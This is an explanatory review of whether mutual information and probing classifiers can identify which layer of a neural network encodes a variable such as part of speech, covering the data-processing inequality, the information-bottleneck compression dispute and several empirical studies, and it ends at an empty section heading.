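# Can Information Measures Show Which Layer of a Neural Network Encodes a Variable? Methods, Statistical Tests and Limits

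## Layers, variables and information measured in bits

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output in stages called layers. Each layer is a set of units, and each unit computes a number, its activation, from the activations of earlier layers. Training adjusts the weights in these computations, but nobody decides in advance what a given layer should compute. Researchers therefore study the layers afterwards, and often make claims such as "layer 8 encodes part of speech". This means that, in a particular language model (a network trained to predict words in text), the activations of the eighth layer reflect whether a word is a noun, a verb or something else. The usual evidence is that a score for how much each layer reveals about the variable, here part of speech, is higher at layer 8 than elsewhere. Researchers disagree about whether such a comparison can support the claim.

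Claims of this kind are common. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, looked for eight linguistic properties in Google's language model BERT. They placed part of speech in the earliest layers, followed by sentence structure and then by which expressions refer to the same thing. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reports that part of speech is "encoded consistently from around layer 3" of a different model, DeBERTa. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on syntax in language models. Of these, 56 identified where syntactic information was easiest to recover, most often the middle layers.

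Graichen and colleagues add that these studies typically describe the favoured layers as encoding syntax more strongly, without claiming that the other layers don't encode it. This claim is comparative, so it fails if all layers score about the same, even if they all score well. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) found that classifiers for each part of speech scored about equally well at every layer, apart from a slight dip in the last few.

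### Three meanings of "encodes"

The claim that layer 8 encodes part of speech can mean that the layer's activations carry information about part of speech, in any form. It can also mean that this information is easy to extract there, for example with a weighted sum of the activations, or that the network itself relies on the information at that layer to produce its output.

Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, gave each meaning a formal definition while auditing a benchmark on which models infer the intentions of drones from video:

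- A representation encodes a variable if the mutual information between the two (defined below) exceeds some positive threshold.
- A family of readouts, such as all linear functions, decodes the variable if at least one member predicts it with an average error below a chosen tolerance.
- A classifier uses the variable if forcing the variable to a different value changes the distribution of the classifier's outputs.

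Encoding in this sense depends only on the representation and the variable. Decodability also depends on the readout family and the tolerance, so two teams can disagree about whether layer 8 "encodes" part of speech because one tried linear readouts and the other tried more flexible ones. Use is a property of the classifier, and reading the variable from a layer cannot establish that the classifier uses it.

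Neuroscientists have drawn similar distinctions for brains. In *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*, Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) distinguish information that is merely present in neural activity from an "explicit" representation, which a neuron could decode in a single step. They add that calling something a representation implies that downstream neurons use the information in a way that contributes to behaviour. The philosopher Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, combines presence and use in one definition. An internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Carrying information, which Yetman measures as mutual information, is only one of these four conditions.

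Decodability and use can differ in real networks too. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision models that count objects in an image. Classifiers could read the count accurately from certain final-layer activations that no longer had any effect on the answer. In the middle layers, swapping activations flipped the answer, although classifiers recovered little about the count from those activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats the step from "decodable" to "used" as an inference that needs its own evidence.

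### Entropy and mutual information

Measuring information in a layer requires deciding what counts as the layer's value. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, treated the whole layer as a single random variable. This variable, the layer state T, consists of all the layer's activations for one input, and it is random because the input is random. When the property of interest belongs to a single word, researchers usually use only the activations at that word's position, which number 1,024 in the larger version of BERT. The target variable Y is the property researchers want to locate, here part of speech.

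Entropy measures how uncertain Y is before anyone looks at the network:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The sum runs over the possible values of Y, and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, and a variable that always takes the same value has 0. The conditional entropy H(Y|T) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once T is known. Mutual information is the difference:

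I(T;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|T)

Suppose that half the words in a text are nouns and half are verbs, and that a unit is on for 80% of the nouns and 20% of the verbs. Without the unit, the uncertainty about a word's class is 1 bit. If the unit is on, the word is a noun with probability 0.8, which leaves −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits. If it is off, the word is a verb with probability 0.8, and the same 0.72 bits remain. The unit therefore carries 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits about the word's class. Guessing the class from the unit is right 80% of the time, although the unit removes only about 28% of the uncertainty. Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, use the same probabilities for a pair of linked coins.

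Mutual information is never negative, and it equals zero exactly when the two variables are independent. It is symmetric, so T provides as much information about Y as Y does about T. It cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, which matters when judging its size. Timme and Lapish point out that half a bit is all the information there is about a variable with an entropy of 0.5 bits, but only a tenth of the information about one with an entropy of 5 bits. Any reversible relabelling or rescaling of T's states leaves mutual information unchanged.

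A third variable can change the picture. The conditional mutual information

I(T;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|T,Z)

is the value of T for predicting Y when Z is already known, as *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) explains it. Timme and Lapish give the example of three magic coins that always land the same way up. Any one of them carries 1 bit about any other, but once the third coin is known that falls to 0 bits, because nothing remains to learn. Knowing a third variable can also raise the information between two others.

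One theorem about these quantities, the data-processing inequality, matters a great deal for comparing layers. Let T′ be the result of some processing of T that has no further access to Y. The three variables then form what *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) defines as a Markov chain, Y → T → T′, meaning that their joint probability factorises as p(y) p(t|y) p(t′|t). The inequality states that

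I(T′;Y) ≤ I(T;Y)

In words, processing T cannot increase the information about Y. This holds whether the processing is deterministic or has randomness in it.

### Probes

Much of the evidence about layers comes from probes, which are models, usually small, that researchers train to predict the target variable from a layer state. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes the typical procedure for part of speech, in which researchers train a linear classifier to map the model's activations to part-of-speech labels for each word, then test it on words it has not seen. *Conditional probing* (2021) more formally defines the probe as a member of a stated family of functions, each of which maps a representation to a probability distribution over the labels. Researchers fit the probe on one set of examples and score it on a separate set. Tenney and colleagues also froze BERT's weights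 while fitting the probe, so that the training could not change the network's activations.

A probe's score depends on both the layer and the probe's family of functions, so it reflects usable information (what a specified family of decoders can extract) more directly than it reflects mutual information. Reliable success on new examples shows that the layer contains some information about the variable. Failure is harder to interpret because, as Su and Zhang note, it has three possible explanations: the representation lacks the signal, the probe is too weak to find it, or the sample is too small for the effect to show.

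### A network with two bits of input

A small network makes these definitions easier to compare. Its inputs are two fair, independent bits, A and B. Layer 1 has two units, which copy the two bits. Layer 2 has one unit, which holds A XOR B ("exclusive or"). This is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. The target variable is also A XOR B.

| A | B | Layer 1 state | Layer 2 state | Target |
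|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |

All four rows are equally likely and the target is 1 in two of them, so H(Y) = 1 bit. The two bits of layer 1 together determine the target, because it depends only on whether they differ. The remaining uncertainty is therefore 0, and I(T₁;Y) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Layer 2 is equal to the target, so I(T₂;Y) = 1 bit as well.

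Now take the units of layer 1 one at a time. If A is 0, the target is 0 or 1 with equal probability, depending on B. If A is 1, the same holds. Knowing A leaves the full bit of uncertainty in place, and I(A;Y) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits. By the same reasoning B alone carries 0 bits. Once A is known, though, B decides everything, so I(B;Y|A) = 1 bit. The chain rule of mutual information ties these figures together:

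I(A,B;Y) = I(A;Y) + I(B;Y|A) = 0 + 1 = 1 bit

Timme and Lapish describe systems like this one as purely synergistic, since the parts provide information only in combination. A researcher who measured each unit separately would find no information about the variable in layer 1 and one bit in layer 2, and might conclude that the variable first appears in layer 2. But each whole layer carries one bit. Real nervous systems show a milder version of this effect. Hu and colleagues cite recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which task variables could still be decoded from the population after the experimenters excluded the individually selective neurons.

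### Estimates, trials and runs

The probabilities in the two-bit network are known, so its information values are exact. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby came close to this with a real network by using a small task. Each input was 12 binary digits, so there were only 4,096 possible patterns, and they ran all of them through the network. They still had to sort each unit's activation into one of 30 intervals before they could tabulate the layer states.

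With a language model nobody can list every possible input, and researchers work from estimates. An estimate is a value computed from a finite sample in place of the true probabilities. The simplest kind, the plug-in estimate, puts observed frequencies where the formula has probabilities. Suppose that someone tests the two-bit network eight times and chance supplies the input (0, 0) three times, (0, 1) once, (1, 0) three times and (1, 1) once. In this sample the target equals A in six cases out of eight, and the plug-in estimate of I(A;Y) is 0.19 bits. The true value is 0. (Errors from small samples usually run upward in this way, a tendency known as sampling bias.)

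Each of those eight tests is a trial, meaning one presentation of an input. When a network steers an agent, for example through a maze, a trial is one episode of the agent's behaviour. A run is one network trained from its own random starting weights. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby repeated their calculations over 50 runs. Trials within one run share the same weights, so ten thousand of them can describe that network very precisely without showing whether a second network, trained in the same way, would look similar.

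When two layers receive different scores, the cause may be a real difference in the network, as the claim of location asserts, but that claim may hold for one set of weights and fail for another. In *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?* (2026), probes that distinguished idiomatic from conventional sentences did best between layers 12 and 16 of Llama-3.2-1B, with an accuracy of 0.975. In Gemma-3-1B, a model of similar size, accuracy peaked at 0.85 at layer 0, the input layer, and generally declined in later layers. Further training can also change how scores vary across a single model's layers. In *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026), part of speech generally became easier to decode in the later layers of Llama-3-8B after further training, including in comparison models whose extra training did not specifically target parts of speech.

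The choice of inputs can also change the difference between two scores, or even its sign. Su and Zhang compared how well readouts from one representation tracked two measurements of the same drone motion. Over 154 video sequences, the two correlations differed by −0.205. When they restored three excluded sequences with extreme values, the difference became +0.067. They compared two targets rather than two layers, but a gap between layers is also a difference between two scores and can be just as sensitive to the choice of inputs.

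Finally, the estimator can produce a difference by itself. *DirectProbe* (2021) reports that the accuracy of the same classifier, retrained on the same task, varied by up to about 8%. A three-point gap between layers that were each probed once is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) probed ten models for 58 properties of words, such as how concrete or emotionally positive a word is. They presented each word alone, in a fixed question about its meaning, or in 50 natural sentences whose activations they averaged. Words in isolation gave uneven profiles across layers with later peaks, while words in context gave flatter profiles that stayed at 80–90% of the peak through large parts of the network. The effects of this choice were about as large as the differences between models, though they can't be attributed to the estimator alone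 because the choice also changes the inputs.

Tenney and colleagues found something similar within a single network, the larger BERT model, which has 24 layers. They measured how much each added layer improved a probe's score, and how much weight a probe with access to all the layers learned to give each one. For many of the properties, the improvements were largest in layers 1 to 7, while the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. They attribute the early gains to shallow cues, which let a probe guess many easy cases long before the network has resolved the hard ones.

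## The case for reading a variable's location from mutual information

The two conflicting scores for BERT both came from probes, so each depended on what a probe could learn from the activations. Researchers who prefer mutual information want a score that depends only on the layer and the target variable.

Mutual information is appealing partly because it can detect any kind of dependence. Shwartz-Ziv (2021), in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, contrasts it with correlation, which can miss nonlinear relationships. Suppose a unit's activation is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the target variable is 1 when the activation is nonzero and 0 otherwise. Their correlation is zero because the target has the same value at −1 as at 1. But the activation determines the target completely, so their mutual information equals the target's entropy, 0.92 bits.

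Mutual information also requires no assumption about how a layer codes the variable, which is one reason *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex* (Tafazoli, Safaai and colleagues, 2017) used it for recordings from rats. Mutual information sets an upper limit on how well any decoder could reconstruct an image feature from a neuron's response on a single trial. A more flexible probe might succeed on a layer where a linear one fails, but it could not exceed this limit.

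The scores are also comparable across layers. Whether a layer has 12 units or 2, its score lies between zero bits and the entropy of the target. Reversible transformations leave mutual information unchanged, so two layers that hold the same content in different codes get the same score.

### The information plane

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby described each layer by two numbers: I(X;T), the information its state T carries about the input X, and I(T;Y), the information T carries about the correct label Y. These are the layer's coordinates in what they called the information plane. In the two-bit network described earlier, layer 1 copies both input bits and sits at (2, 1), while layer 2 sits at (1, 1). Layer 2 no longer distinguishes input (0, 1) from (1, 0), or (0, 0) from (1, 1), so it has lost one bit about the input, but that bit was not needed to determine the label.

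Behind this picture lies a theory that Tishby and others proposed in 1999, the information bottleneck. It holds that the best representation minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

where β sets how much a bit about the label is worth compared with a bit about the input. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby wanted to know whether training moves layers towards this optimum. Their experiment ran as follows:

1. The 12 binary digits of each input stood for 12 points on a sphere. The label followed a rule that gives the same answer however one rotates the sphere, which divides the 4,096 patterns into 64 groups. A layer could therefore keep everything relevant to the label in at most 6 bits (log₂ 64), half of the 12 bits in the input. They made the label slightly random, so that the input carried about 0.99 bits about it.
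2. They trained networks with up to seven hidden layers (the layers after the input), which narrowed from 12 units to 2. In the main experiment each network trained on a random 85% of the patterns.
3. At successive points in training, they recorded every layer's state for all the patterns. With activations sorted into 30 intervals, as described earlier, a layer's state was the combination of intervals across its units.
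4. They tabulated which patterns produced which state. If every pattern has its own state, I(X;T) is 12 bits, and if patterns share states in pairs, it is 11 bits. For I(T;Y), they combined the label probabilities of the patterns that shared a state, which shows how much uncertainty about the label the state leaves.
5. They repeated all this over the 50 runs, each with its own random training sample.

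Before training, information about the label dropped sharply from the early layers to the deep ones. In the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the label, a phase Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby called fitting. Over the next several thousand epochs, the layers slowly lost information about the input, I(X;T), which they called compression. The change came at around epoch 350, when the weight updates stopped pointing in a consistent direction and became mostly noise. They argued that this noise caused the compression, and that compression was largely responsible for the networks' ability to handle patterns outside the training sample. But in networks trained on only 5% of the patterns, the second phase also removed information about the label.

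This account is now mainly of historical interest. Other researchers disputed the compression phase, and *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) cites a 2018 analysis according to which binned estimates can reflect clustering of activations rather than a real loss of information.

Researchers kept using the method after the dispute, and it is of some use for locating information. By the data-processing inequality, an earlier layer has at least as much mutual information with both the input and the label as a later one. The information plane therefore shows the depth at which information disappears. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby also found that the early layers kept most of the information about the input and label even with random weights, so high mutual information in those layers is not evidence that training put it there.

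They insisted that the whole layer is the right thing to measure. The 50 networks followed similar paths and ended at nearby points in the plane, although their individual weights had little in common. They concluded from this that attempts to interpret single neurons "can be meaningless".

### Information beyond the current input

A layer that merely mirrors its input gets a high score in the information plane. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, thought that this was too little to count as representing anything. Their example is a digital camera. Its internal state matches the scene in front of it, but the light on the chip fully determines that state, and the camera has learned nothing that will affect what it does next. They proposed to count only the information about the environment that goes beyond what the sensors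 currently provide:

R = I(E;M|S) = H(M|S) − H(M|E,S)

Here E is the state of the environment, M the internal state of the system and S the state of its sensors. Suppose an agent has seen an object move left or right, with equal probability, and the object is now out of view. The sensors are blank, so they leave one bit of uncertainty about the direction. If one internal node has stored the direction, H(M|S) is 1 bit and H(M|E,S) is 0, so their difference, R, is 1 bit. In the camera, S determines M, so both terms and R are 0.

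The same arithmetic applies to any feedforward network, in which activations pass from input to output and nothing remains from earlier inputs. Each layer is a function of the current input, so knowing S leaves no uncertainty about M. R is therefore zero at every layer and for every variable, even where a probe would decode the variable perfectly. Random noise in the units doesn't change this, as long as the noise is unrelated to the environment. R detects memory, so it cannot rank the layers of such a network.

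A positive R is evidence of memory only if S records the sensors in full. If M reflects details of the input that the researcher's version of S leaves out, R can be positive without any memory. In a language model, R is zero if S is defined as the entire text so far, but it can be positive if S is defined as only the current word, since the activations at that word also draw on earlier words.

Marstaller and colleagues measured R in simulated agents that had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The blocks fell diagonally, and each agent's four sensors had a gap in the middle, so only three of the eight possible sensor readings identified a block's size. To find a block's direction, an agent had to compare sensor readings from at least two moments. Each agent also had two motor nodes and ten internal nodes. The researchers evolved the networks through 10,000 generations of mutation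 and selection, 200 times with artificial neural networks and 200 times with "Markov brains", which are networks of logic gates whose nodes are either on or off. They reduced the environment to four yes-or-no facts: whether any sensor was active, whether the block was to the left or right, whether it was large or small, and which way it was moving.

R rose over the generations in both kinds of network, but more in the Markov brains. Of the 200 Markov brains, 18 reached perfect performance, while the best neural network made 77 correct decisions out of 80. Evolved Markov brains with higher R tended to perform better (a rank correlation of 0.55), but there was no significant correlation among the neural networks. Schossau, Adami and Hintze (2018), in *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems*, describe R as "what a brain knows about its world with its eyes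 closed". They add that R need not correlate with success, since an agent may carry information about an approaching threat and fail to respond.

The timing gave more direct evidence of memory. Beyond what the sensors provided, the internal states carried more information about the environment two steps earlier than about the current environment. The amount was lower at three steps back than at two.

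Marstaller and colleagues also tried to locate each fact by computing R for single nodes of one perfect Markov brain. Some nodes mostly carried one fact and others carried several. They describe representations as generally "smeared" over several nodes, and note that a pair of nodes can carry more about a fact than the sum of their separate scores, much like A and B in the two-bit network. A map of single nodes can miss this. Finding the group that best represents each fact would require searching all the ways of dividing up the network.

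Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami (2018) later measured smearing in *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence*. For each pair of facts, they take the smaller of the two amounts of information a node carries about them, then add up the results. A node that carries 0.2 bits about the block's direction, 0.5 bits about its location and 0.3 bits about its size scores 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.7 bits. A node that carries information about only one fact scores 0. A second version compares pairs of nodes for each fact.

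Among agents that had evolved to perform a similar task perfectly, Markov brains had the least smeared representations and simple recurrent networks had the most smeared. LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with a more elaborate memory, came in between. Markov brains also coped best with sensor noise, and Hintze and colleagues attribute this to their less smeared representations. That is plausible, but they fitted their trend line to the averages of just three types of network, which differ in many other ways.

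### Relays inside a layer

An ordinary image classifier has no memory, so R would be zero throughout. *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks* (Hintze and Adami, 2023) introduces a measure that can be used for such networks, called relay information. It is the information shared by the true class of the input, the network's answer and a chosen group of hidden units, conditioned on the remaining hidden units. Because of this conditioning, a unit that only copies another scores zero.

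Their test network had a single hidden layer of 20 units and classified images of handwritten digits. To find the units that matter for a digit, they started with all 20, removed the unit whose removal reduced relay information the least, and repeated this until one was left. This takes 210 calculations, whereas testing every group takes more than a million. They also ran the exhaustive search, and fewer than 0.9% of groups carried as much information as those the shortcut found.

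Hintze and Adami also built a network in which they knew which units encoded each digit. They trained ten small networks, each with two hidden units, to recognise one digit each, then combined them. The method correctly identified the pair of units for each digit. In the normally trained network, it found the information about each digit spread over many units, often redundantly. They then disabled groups of units to see how much recognition suffered. Relay information accounted for at least 75% of the variance in the damage in the combined network, but for 45% in the normally trained one.

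The method handles redundancy poorly: if two groups of units carry the same information, removing a unit from either loses no information, so which group remains is arbitrary. Relay information can distinguish groups of units within a layer, but it gives no grounds for preferring one whole layer to another. Everything passes through the hidden layer, so that layer as a whole relays all the information that the answer contains about the class. In a deeper network, the same would be true of every layer in the chain.

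### Visual properties in VGG-16 and in rat cortex

Single-unit scores differ between layers, and some of the most detailed results come from a comparison between an image classifier and the brains of rats. Tafazoli and colleagues recorded the brain data from 771 units (single neurons or small clusters) in 26 anaesthetised rats, along four visual areas that run from the primary visual cortex, V1, to an area called LL. They showed the rats ten objects, each in many positions, sizes and other variations. The median information a unit carried about which image was on the screen fell from about 0.12 bits in V1 to about 0.06 bits in LL.

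To find out what had been lost, they split this total into information about luminance (the amount of light falling in the part of the image that a neuron responds to) and information about everything else once luminance is known. Almost all of the decline was in information about luminance. They then measured how much information each unit carried about an object's identity across its different views. LL ranked last of the four areas when they included all pairs of objects, but first when they kept only pairs with nearly equal luminance. A neuron that responds to brightness can distinguish a bright object from a dim one without encoding the shape of either, and this had inflated the scores of the earlier areas.

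Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022), in *Prune and distill*, looked for similar trends in VGG-16, a network that classifies photographs. They sampled 250 units from each layer and recorded their activations for 1,500 images. For each unit, they sorted the activations and the values of a visual property into 20 intervals each. They then estimated the mutual information between the two, corrected it for sampling bias, divided it by the entropy of the property and averaged over units. The table shows the results alongside those from earlier recordings in rats.

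| Property | Trained VGG-16 | VGG-16 with random weights | Rat visual areas, from V1 to LL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luminosity | Falls steadily, after a large loss in layer 1 | Falls gradually from a higher level | Falls |
| Contrast | Peaks at layer 3, then falls sharply | Lower than in the trained network early on, higher in late layers | Falls |
| Orientation of the main edge | Peaks at layer 5, then falls sharply | No such peak; higher than in the trained network in late layers | Fewer neurons tuned to orientation |
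| Corners (the two main edges) | Peaks at layer 5, then falls more gradually | No such peak | More neurons tuned to several orientations |
| Object category | Low for half the depth, then rises steeply | No trend | Rises |

Single units therefore carry less information about simple properties in deeper layers, while information about the object's category appears in late layers. To test whether training causes this decline, Muratore and colleagues built hybrid networks with trained weights up to a certain layer and random weights after it. Information about contrast kept increasing through most of the random layers, so the architecture alone does not explain its decline in the trained network. Information about orientation fell even when the later layers were random, but less than in the trained network.

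They tested populations of units only for the object's category, using linear classifiers instead of mutual information. Each classifier used 100 units from one layer to choose between ten categories. Accuracy rose along with the single-unit information in the second half of the network and was nearly perfect at the end. In the first half, accuracy was above chance, and about the same in the trained network as in the random one. Populations therefore allowed some classification in layers where the average single unit carried little information about category.

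Muratore and colleagues point out that an average over single units can rise and fall with depth, because the data-processing inequality does not constrain it. The peak at layer 5 means that the average unit there carries the most information about edge orientation, not that layer 5 as a whole carries more than layer 4. The target also changes with depth, because they scored each unit on the patch of the image it receives, and deeper units receive larger patches.

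### Recent comparisons

Studies from 2025 and 2026 still compare layers with mutual information, and they too differ in what they score.

*The Generalization Ridge* (2025) scores whole layers of language models by estimating the mutual information between each layer's hidden state and the word or word fragment that comes next in the text. The estimate is "matrix-based", meaning it is computed from a table of similarities between examples rather than from estimated probabilities. Across models and tasks, the score went through the same three phases from the early to the late layers. The study uses this curve to describe where predictive content is preserved and where it diminishes.

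*Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) also treats each hidden layer as a single variable, in networks whose units are on or off. Binary units remove the need to choose intervals, but the number of possible states doubles with each added unit, so a layer of 20 units has more than a million.

*Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) instead scores single neurons, in a version of the image classifier ResNet-18 whose units fire in discrete spikes. For each neuron, it measures the mutual information between the number of spikes per image, from 0 to 4, and the image's class, one of 100. Neurons in deeper layers carried more information about the class. However, a count with five possible values can carry at most 2.3 bits (log₂ 5), and identifying one of 100 equally common classes takes 6.6 bits. So even the best neuron leaves most of the uncertainty about the class, and its score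 doesn't show how much of that uncertainty the other neurons in its layer would remove.

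## The case that mutual information cannot single out a layer

The whole state of a late layer cannot carry more information about a variable than the whole state of an earlier layer, although the average neuron can carry more in the late layer. If researchers could measure the mutual information between each whole layer state and the variable exactly, the input would score at least as high as every layer after it, so no middle layer could have the highest score on its own.

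### Why information falls with depth

In a feedforward network, layer 1 is a function of the input X, layer 2 is a function of layer 1, and so on. With the target variable Y they form a Markov chain, Y → X → T₁ → T₂ → …, and the data-processing inequality applies at every step. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, write out the result, which for a network of L layers is:

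I(X;Y) ≥ I(T₁;Y) ≥ I(T₂;Y) ≥ … ≥ I(T_L;Y)

If the step from one layer to the next is one-to-one, different states of the first layer always produce different states of the second. The first layer's state can then be recovered from the second's, so the two layers have the same mutual information with every variable. They can also match on a particular variable when the step is not one-to-one. In the two-bit network, layer 2 merges only inputs that have the same target, so the merging loses no information about the target.

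*Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (Armano, 2025) divides the uncertainty that a layer leaves about the target into two parts. One is H(Y|X), the uncertainty that remains even given the complete input. The other is the uncertainty the network adds by discarding relevant information. Only the second part can differ between layers, and it cannot decrease with depth.

This is a problem for claims that a particular layer encodes a variable. The pixels of a photograph carry at least as much information about the object in it as any layer of an image classifier does. Similarly, layers 1 to 7 of a language model, and the text itself, carry at least as much information about part of speech as layer 8 does. A drop after layer 8 would show that layer 9 loses some of this information, but it would not distinguish layer 8 from layer 7.

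The chain assumes that each layer receives only the previous layer's output. If some connections skip a layer, information can bypass it, and the inequality then holds only for everything the network passes forward at a given depth.

### The dispute over compression

In Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's experiment, the deeper layers seemed to lose information about the input as training went on. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, explain why this cannot have been a loss of mutual information. The networks were deterministic, and their hidden units used tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1. Tanh is strictly monotone, so a larger input always gives a larger output. In such networks I(X;T) takes one of two values:

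- If the inputs vary continuously, it is infinite, because a real number can hold unlimited detail.
- If the inputs come from a finite list, it equals the entropy of the input. Different inputs produce different layer states, except for a set of weights so small that random weights have zero probability of falling in it.

Neither value depends on the weights, so training cannot change it. This is true even when deeper layers have fewer units, because a network can store differences between inputs in arbitrarily fine variations of its activations.

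Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used 4,096 equally likely input patterns, and each pattern produced a distinct state in every hidden layer. The true mutual information between the input and each hidden layer was therefore 12 bits throughout training, and every hidden layer carried the same information about the label, roughly 0.99 bits. The lower estimates came from sorting each unit's activations into 30 intervals. A layer of two units has only 900 (30 × 30) binned states, too few to keep 4,096 patterns apart, so its estimate could not exceed 9.8 bits (log₂ 900). When Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the calculation with narrower intervals, the estimates converged to 12 bits.

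For continuous inputs, layers that all have infinite I(X;T) can still differ in how much information they have about a particular target. Suppose the input is two independent real numbers, and a layer keeps one exactly and drops the other. The layer has infinite information about the input but none about the number it dropped.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, had already shown how much the estimates depend on the activation function. They repeated the experiment with ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values as they are. They divided the range of activations, up to the largest value any unit reached during training, into 100 intervals. In the ReLU layers, the estimated information about the input rose throughout training, with no compression.

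They traced the difference to the intervals, using a model with one hidden unit. The unit multiplies a normally distributed input by a weight w and then applies tanh. As w grows from zero, the activations spread over more of the 30 intervals and the binned estimate rises. When w becomes very large, nearly all activations lie close to −1 or 1, so they fall into just two intervals and the estimate drops to about 1 bit. The true information is infinite for every nonzero w. With ReLU, half of the activations stay at zero while the other half spread over ever more intervals, so the estimate never falls. A tanh network that starts with small weights and ends with large ones will therefore appear to compress its input.

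According to Lorenzen and colleagues, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied during the paper's public review that their critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly", and presented a ReLU network that did show compression. Saxe and colleagues then tried two other kinds of estimator and still found no compression in the ReLU layers.

Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, found a weakness in the ReLU analysis. The largest activations differed by up to a factor of a hundred between layers and stages of training, so with one set of intervals for the whole network, all of a layer's activations could fall in the lowest interval. They instead set the boundaries separately for each layer and epoch, so that every interval contained the same number of distinct activation values. With these intervals, some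 ReLU networks showed compression, while others with the same design but different starting weights showed only fitting, or neither. The curve averaged over 50 runs was nearly flat.

Each choice of intervals assumes which differences between activations matter. With fixed intervals, a layer gets a low score just for having small activations. Adaptive intervals avoid this by scaling the resolution to each layer's activations, but the network does not use that resolution either. In the journal version of *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) conclude that the curves largely reflect the assumptions used to get a finite value, and that better estimators alone would not solve this. They describe linear networks that compute the same function but receive different information scores once one assumes noise in their hidden layers. One attraction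 of mutual information was that reversible rescaling leaves it unchanged, but rescaling can change scores computed with fixed intervals or fixed noise.

Lorenzen and colleagues, drawing on a 2020 review, list six later studies that observed compression, six that did not and nine with mixed results.

### Networks with limited precision

Intervals and noise are less arbitrary if they are part of the network. Goldfeld and colleagues therefore added a little noise to the output of every hidden unit, during and after training. The noise makes I(X;T) finite and lets it change with the weights. Moderate noise did little harm to accuracy. A classifier for handwritten digits made 50 errors on its validation images without noise, 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, 86 at 0.2 and 2,200 at 0.5.

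Goldfeld and colleagues then estimated the information in a noisy version of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's network. Guaranteeing an error within about 10% of the plot's scale would have taken four billion samples, so they used four million after checking that more made no difference. Compression occurred when the layer states of inputs from the same class clustered so tightly that the noise made them hard to tell apart. When they changed the training so that the units stayed away from the extremes of tanh, the clusters and the compression disappeared, and accuracy on new inputs was slightly higher (98% against 97%).

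The binned estimates rose and fell with the same clustering, so they are a reasonable way to track how tightly a layer groups its inputs, which is itself of interest. But a layer can group words by part of speech without carrying any more information about part of speech than the layer before it.

Goldfeld and colleagues also examined a digit classifier without noise. They recorded only whether each activation was positive, which is about as coarse as binning can be. Even so, nearly every one of 10,000 images had its own binned state in every layer throughout training, because the layers had so many units. Binning therefore lost almost no information about which image was the input.

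Lorenzen and colleagues removed the need to estimate mutual information. They trained networks whose units can take at most 256 values (8 bits), and the networks computed with these rounded values during training. Each layer therefore has a finite number of states, and counting how often each state occurs gives the exact mutual information over the dataset. They did this for Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's task, with 50 runs for each activation function.

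In the tanh networks, the output layer and the last hidden layer went through fitting and compression. Information in the earlier hidden layers stayed high and nearly constant. In the ReLU networks, every layer lost some information, which is possible because ReLU turns all negative values into zero. But no hidden layer showed compression during training. The original finding was therefore not purely a product of binning, but as the critics said, it does not hold for every network.

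Even exact values of mutual information may not distinguish one layer from another. Two units with 256 values each have 65,536 possible joint states, 16 for every input pattern, so even a very narrow layer can give each pattern its own state. To get informative curves for handwritten digits, Lorenzen and colleagues had to include a layer of only two units, which limited the network's accuracy to around 90%. Wider networks exceeded 95%, but every layer except the last had the same, maximal information. Rounding to 4 bits made more layers distinguishable but reduced the network's accuracy.

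They also repeated the older binned analysis. With 30 intervals in a ReLU network, some later layers appeared to carry more information about the label than earlier ones, which the data-processing inequality rules out. Readers can check published comparisons the same way, because when an estimate for whole layer states rises with depth, the rise comes from the estimator.

### BERT and the sentence it reads

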